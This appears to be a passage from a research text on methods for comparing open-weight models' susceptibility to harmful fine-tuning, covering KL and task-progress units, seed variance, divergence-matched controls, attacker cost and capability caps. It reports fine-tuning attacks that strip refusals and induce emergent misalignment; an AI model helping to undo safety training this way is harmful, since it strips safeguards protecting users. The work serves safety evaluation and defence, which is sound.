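1. Before any training, choose the misbehaviour questions, two sets of reference prompts (neutral prompts and held-out training prompts), and a rule for estimating values between checkpoints. The choice of unit can reverse a ranking, so the experimenter should also name the main unit now, before seeing any results.
2. Train one copy of each model on the attack data and another on the control data. Save checkpoints more often at the start, for example at steps 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32. Widely spaced checkpoints would miss most of the learning in a fast learner like DeepSeek-V3.1.
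3. At each checkpoint, record forward KL on each set of prompts, the weight change in each layer (mainly for comparisons within one model), the held-out loss, and the rates of misaligned and incoherent answers.
4. Plot misbehaviour against each unit in turn, with one curve per model.
5. Compare the models only over the range of values that both of them reached.
6. Repeat everything with several random seeds.

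Using two sets of prompts separates the change that the attack targets from the change that spreads beyond it. Similarly, *SAFE-DRIFT* (2026), a method for choosing fine-tuning data, is designed to maximize the gain on a target task while keeping KL from the original model, measured on a reference set outside that task, within a fixed limit.

The random seed can change whether a model becomes misaligned. Three of the 12 open-weight models that Schreiber and Goldstein tested became misaligned in one run but not in the other. For Llama-3.1-70B, the gap between attack and control was 0.99 points out of 10 with one seed and 2.06 with the other, a standard deviation of about 0.76. If other models vary as much, a study needs about five seeds per model to distinguish two models whose true gaps differ by 1 point. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025), which covers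 150 fine-tuned checkpoints, also reports that harmfulness scores differ between seeds with the same data and settings.

Repeating training runs takes a lot of computing. A study with two models, five seeds, an attack and a control, and six checkpoints per run needs 120 sets of measurements. Domingues and colleagues used a single seed for each of their 104 attack runs, citing computing costs. Their confidence intervals therefore account for the choice of test questions but not for chance differences between training runs.

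### Two models, three verdicts

Suppose an experimenter attacks two models with the same recipe and saves three checkpoints of each. KL is the total divergence from the original model per answer, measured on neutral prompts. Progress is the fall in held-out loss divided by the largest possible fall, which depends on an assumed minimum loss. The figures are invented.

| Checkpoint | KL, A | KL, B | Progress, A | Progress, B | Misaligned, A | Misaligned, B |
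|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.02 | 0.05 | 40% | 30% | 1% | 2% |
| 2 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 80% | 60% | 6% | 6% |
| 3 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 95% | 90% | 20% | 18% |

After equal numbers of steps, the models finish close together, at 20% and 18%.

At a KL of 0.20, model B is at its second checkpoint and gives 6% misaligned answers. Model A is halfway between its second and third checkpoints, and linear interpolation between those checkpoints gives an estimate of 13%. By this measure, A's rate of misaligned answers is more than twice B's.

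At 80% progress, A is at its second checkpoint, where 6% of its answers are misaligned. B is two-thirds of the way from its second checkpoint to its third, which puts its rate at 14%, now more than twice A's.

The reversal holds across the full ranges where the two models overlap. A is more misaligned throughout the shared KL range, 0.05 to 0.30, and B is more misaligned throughout the shared progress range, 40% to 90%. The models can't be compared above a KL of 0.30 because A has no measurements there. Extending A's last line segment to 0.60 would give 41%, but that figure is only an extrapolation.

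Each verdict depends on a convention, however. If B's answers were twice as long as A's and the experimenter reported KL per byte, B's values would halve relative to A's, to 0.025, 0.10 and 0.30. Both models would then give 6% misaligned answers at a KL of 0.10, and they would differ by only two percentage points at 0.30. The loss comparison is sensitive to the assumed floor. If A's largest possible fall in loss were 11% greater than the experimenter assumed, A's progress would be 36%, 72% and 85.5%, and both models would give about 14% misaligned answers at 80% progress. Before publishing a ranking, an experimenter should try changes like these and report which ones overturn it.

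### What to claim when the units disagree

The two results are compatible because B suffers less damage per nat than A but diverges much further while learning the same share of the task. At 80% progress, A's KL is 0.10 nats and B's is about 0.47.

The experimenter can therefore report that the two models finish about equally misaligned under this recipe, that A is more misaligned at equal divergence on neutral prompts, and that B is more misaligned at equal progress on the task. The data doesn't show that either model is more susceptible overall, and averaging the last two comparisons would hide their disagreement.

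Which result matters more depends on the reader. A company that rejects any fine-tuned model above a KL limit should worry more about A, because just inside that limit a copy of A would be more misaligned than a copy of B. A company that instead stops training once a model has learned 80% of a task should worry more about B.

A ranking of the models is more credible if it is the same in every unit, but the units could still share a fault. For example, loss reduction and reverse KL on the training prompts average the same log-ratio over different answers, so their agreement supports the ranking less than agreement between two unrelated measures would.

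### Controls matched on divergence

Controls like those of Domingues and colleagues match the attack only on its recipe. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) gives an example of subtracting a control. Qwen3.5-9B refused 87.1% of harmful requests before fine-tuning, 78.6% after a harmless fine-tune (the control) and 62.3% after a harmful one. Refusals fell by 24.8 points after the harmful fine-tune and by 8.5 points after the control, though the smaller fall is within the noise for so small a test. Subtracting it leaves 16.3 points attributable to the harmful answers.

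But the harmful run may also have moved the model further. Suppose that it moved the model twice as far as the control did, and that refusals weaken in proportion to movement regardless of the training data. Movement would then explain 17 points of the fall, and the harmful content would explain only 7.8.

An experimenter can test this by comparing the control with an attack checkpoint that has the same KL. If the control's final KL is lower than the attack's, an earlier attack checkpoint will usually match it. The experimenter could instead train the control for longer, until its KL matches that of the attack's final checkpoint.

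The closest published evidence uses shifts in a model's internal activations rather than KL. In *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026) tracked how far fine-tuning shifted the average activations on 115 neutral prompts along seven directions, such as honesty and power-seeking. They divided each shift by the size of the original model's activations, because those sizes varied about 80-fold between models.

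On one dataset, researchers trained models on the same prompts with either harmless or dangerous answers. The harmless runs moved the activations 72% as far as the dangerous ones in Llama and 65% as far in Qwen. If misalignment were proportional to movement, the harmless runs should have produced about two-thirds as much of it. Instead, at most 0.46% of their answers were misaligned, compared with 7.4% to 26.4% after the dangerous runs. The remaining difference in movement is far too small to explain this gap unless misalignment rises very steeply over that last stretch.

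Nghiem and colleagues also found two Llama runs that had moved almost equally far along the main direction of change. The model's answers were misaligned 4.0% of the time after training on insecure code and 29.2% of the time after training on subtly wrong professional advice. Activation movement also has limits as a unit, because under full fine-tuning it levelled off by step 10 in all four models.

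Neutral prompts and held-out training prompts are the practical choices for matching models by divergence. On safety prompts, a control model fine-tuned on harmless data may never diverge from the original as much as the attacked model does. *DataShield* (2026) reports that models fine-tuned on harmless examples selected for low risk had minimal KL divergence from the original on a set of harmful requests.

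A KL penalty can also reduce an attack's divergence to match the control's. *How LLM Task-Adaptation Reshapes Alignment* (2026) reports that stronger penalties generally reduced the change in alignment in both model families. But a penalty can change what the model learns, as it did in Soligo and colleagues' work, so an earlier checkpoint of the unpenalised attack is a better match for the control.

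Matched controls would help most with a model like Ministral-3-14B, whose secure-code control was unusually misaligned. If the experimenter compared different models' controls at equal KL, a high misalignment score for Ministral would suggest that the model is fragile, rather than that the recipe moved it unusually far. The experimenter should report both matched and unmatched controls, because the training answers influence divergence, so matching on divergence raises the causal problems described earlier.

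### The attacker's cost

For someone deciding whether to release a model's weights, the amount of data and computing an attacker would need to reach a set level of harm may matter more than how far the attack would move the model from the original.

*Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) defines one form of this cost:

τ = the smallest number of updates t for which the average loss on the attack data is at most ε

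If the loss never falls that low, τ is infinite. The average is taken over the randomness in training, so estimating it takes several runs. The definition fixes the optimiser and which weights the attacker trains, and any work before the first update must be counted separately.

An experimenter can compare models by setting a threshold for misbehaviour. A threshold for loss would raise the problem of the unknown floor again. With a misbehaviour threshold of 6%, models A and B in the worked case tie, because both reach it at the second checkpoint. If B had ten times as many weights, each step would take roughly ten times as much computing, and B would be harder to attack by that measure.

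A dollar is worth the same whichever model the attacker spends it on, so costs can be compared across models, while KL values may not be comparable. But cost also depends on how fast a model learns, so a cheap attack doesn't show that the model's alignment is fragile.

A single threshold can also mislead. In *A Few Steps Further*, Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues (2026) plotted "cost curves" of harmfulness against the amount of training for six defences on four models, with 21 checkpoints per run. In all 72 defended runs, the model was more harmful at the end than at release, by an average of 0.372 on a scale from 0 to 1. On Llama-3.1-8B at the highest learning rate, every defended model finished within 0.013 of the undefended one. An experimenter who stopped earlier could have ranked the defences confidently, even though the differences largely disappeared with more training. One defence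 did keep harmfulness low throughout training on one model.

Zloczower and colleagues cite a point from research on adversarial examples that few realistic attackers can make 100 attempts at improving an input but not 1,000. Fine-tuning is similarly cheap. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) reports that thousands of steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars.

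Data can cost far more than computing. *Deep Ignorance* reports resistance to up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens of hostile fine-tuning, and suggests that getting good enough data may become an attacker's main obstacle. It cites a set of hazardous-knowledge datasets and tests that cost more than $200,000 to make. A cost estimate should therefore list data and computing separately, since an attacker who already has the data pays only for the computing.

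Any such estimate is only an upper limit, because an untried attack may need fewer resources. Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) note in *TAMPERBENCH* that developers of defences often claim resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of steps, while outside testers have confirmed resistance to several hundred at most.

### A cap on lost ability

In their own benchmark, Hossain and colleagues instead limit how much ability a model may lose and let the attack settings vary. They assume that an attacker wants a model that complies with harmful requests and remains useful.

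The researchers tested 21 open-weight models against nine attacks. For nearly every pair of model and attack, they ran 40 trials with different settings. They discarded any trial that lowered the model's score on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, by more than 10% of its original value. They then took the highest harmfulness score from the remaining trials. This score runs from 0 to 1 and reflects whether the model complies and how specific and convincing its answers are.

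The worst-case score exceeded 0.74 for every model. This design measures how harmful a determined attacker can make a model without ruining it. It also removes much of the worry that one recipe suits some models better than others, because the settings are chosen separately for each model. It reveals little about how much misbehaviour a given amount of change to the model produces. The undefended models with 7 or 8 billion weights all had worst-case scores between 0.86 and 0.90, which leaves almost no room to rank them.

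Average scores across the malicious attacks varied more, and post-training had opposite effects in two model families. These are the averages according to an automated scorer that Hossain and colleagues used as a check on their main one:

| Model | Base version | Post-trained version |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 0.65 | 0.55 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.75 | 0.62 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Llama-3 1B | 0.57 | 0.74 |
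| Llama-3 3B | 0.70 | 0.78 |
| Llama-3 8B | 0.73 | 0.76 |

The Llama result probably doesn't mean that post-training weakened refusals, because the attacked base and post-trained versions refused equally often at 8 billion weights. At that size, the post-trained version gave slightly more specific and convincing answers, and Hossain and colleagues suggest this is because it was still better at following instructions. A harmfulness score that includes answer quality therefore measures ability as well as alignment, even with the cap in place.

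The same mixing makes small models look more resistant. Qwen3-0.6B-Base scored 0.76 on the main scorer and Qwen3-8B-Base scored 0.84, although the two refused at similar rates after the attacks. The small model scored lower because its harmful answers were of lower quality.

Models that lose ability easily also benefit from a cap on capability loss, because their most harmful versions are more likely to exceed it. Domingues and colleagues flag any capability drop above 5 points as a possible confounder, and Ministral-3-14B's average drop was larger than that. A cap might have excluded some of the runs that put Ministral at the top of their ranking. Some defences deliberately make harmful training destroy general ability. This protects against an attacker who needs a capable model, but the model's alignment may be no harder to undo.

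A defence can also reduce a model's capability before the measurement starts. A version of Llama-3-8B hardened with the TAR defence had a worst-case score 0.12 lower than the undefended model's, but it scored only 18% on MMLU-Pro before any attack, compared with about 45% for the undefended model. The cap applies only to further losses, so it does not include this one.

A relative cap is also noisier for weak models. Qwen3-8B started at 59% and was allowed to lose 5.9 points, while the TAR model was allowed to lose 1.8. Hossain and colleagues used 560 questions, which gives a standard error of about 2.1 points for Qwen3-8B's score and 1.6 for the TAR model's. Asking the same questions before and after the attack reduces the noise, but whether a trial on the TAR model passed could still depend on chance.

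An experimenter can vary the cap to see how much it matters. When Hossain and colleagues raised their cap from 10% to 20%, harmfulness rose further, with especially large jumps for Qwen3-0.6B and Qwen3-4B. With no cap, the most harmful version of Qwen3-8B under full fine-tuning scored 18% on MMLU-Pro, down from 59%.
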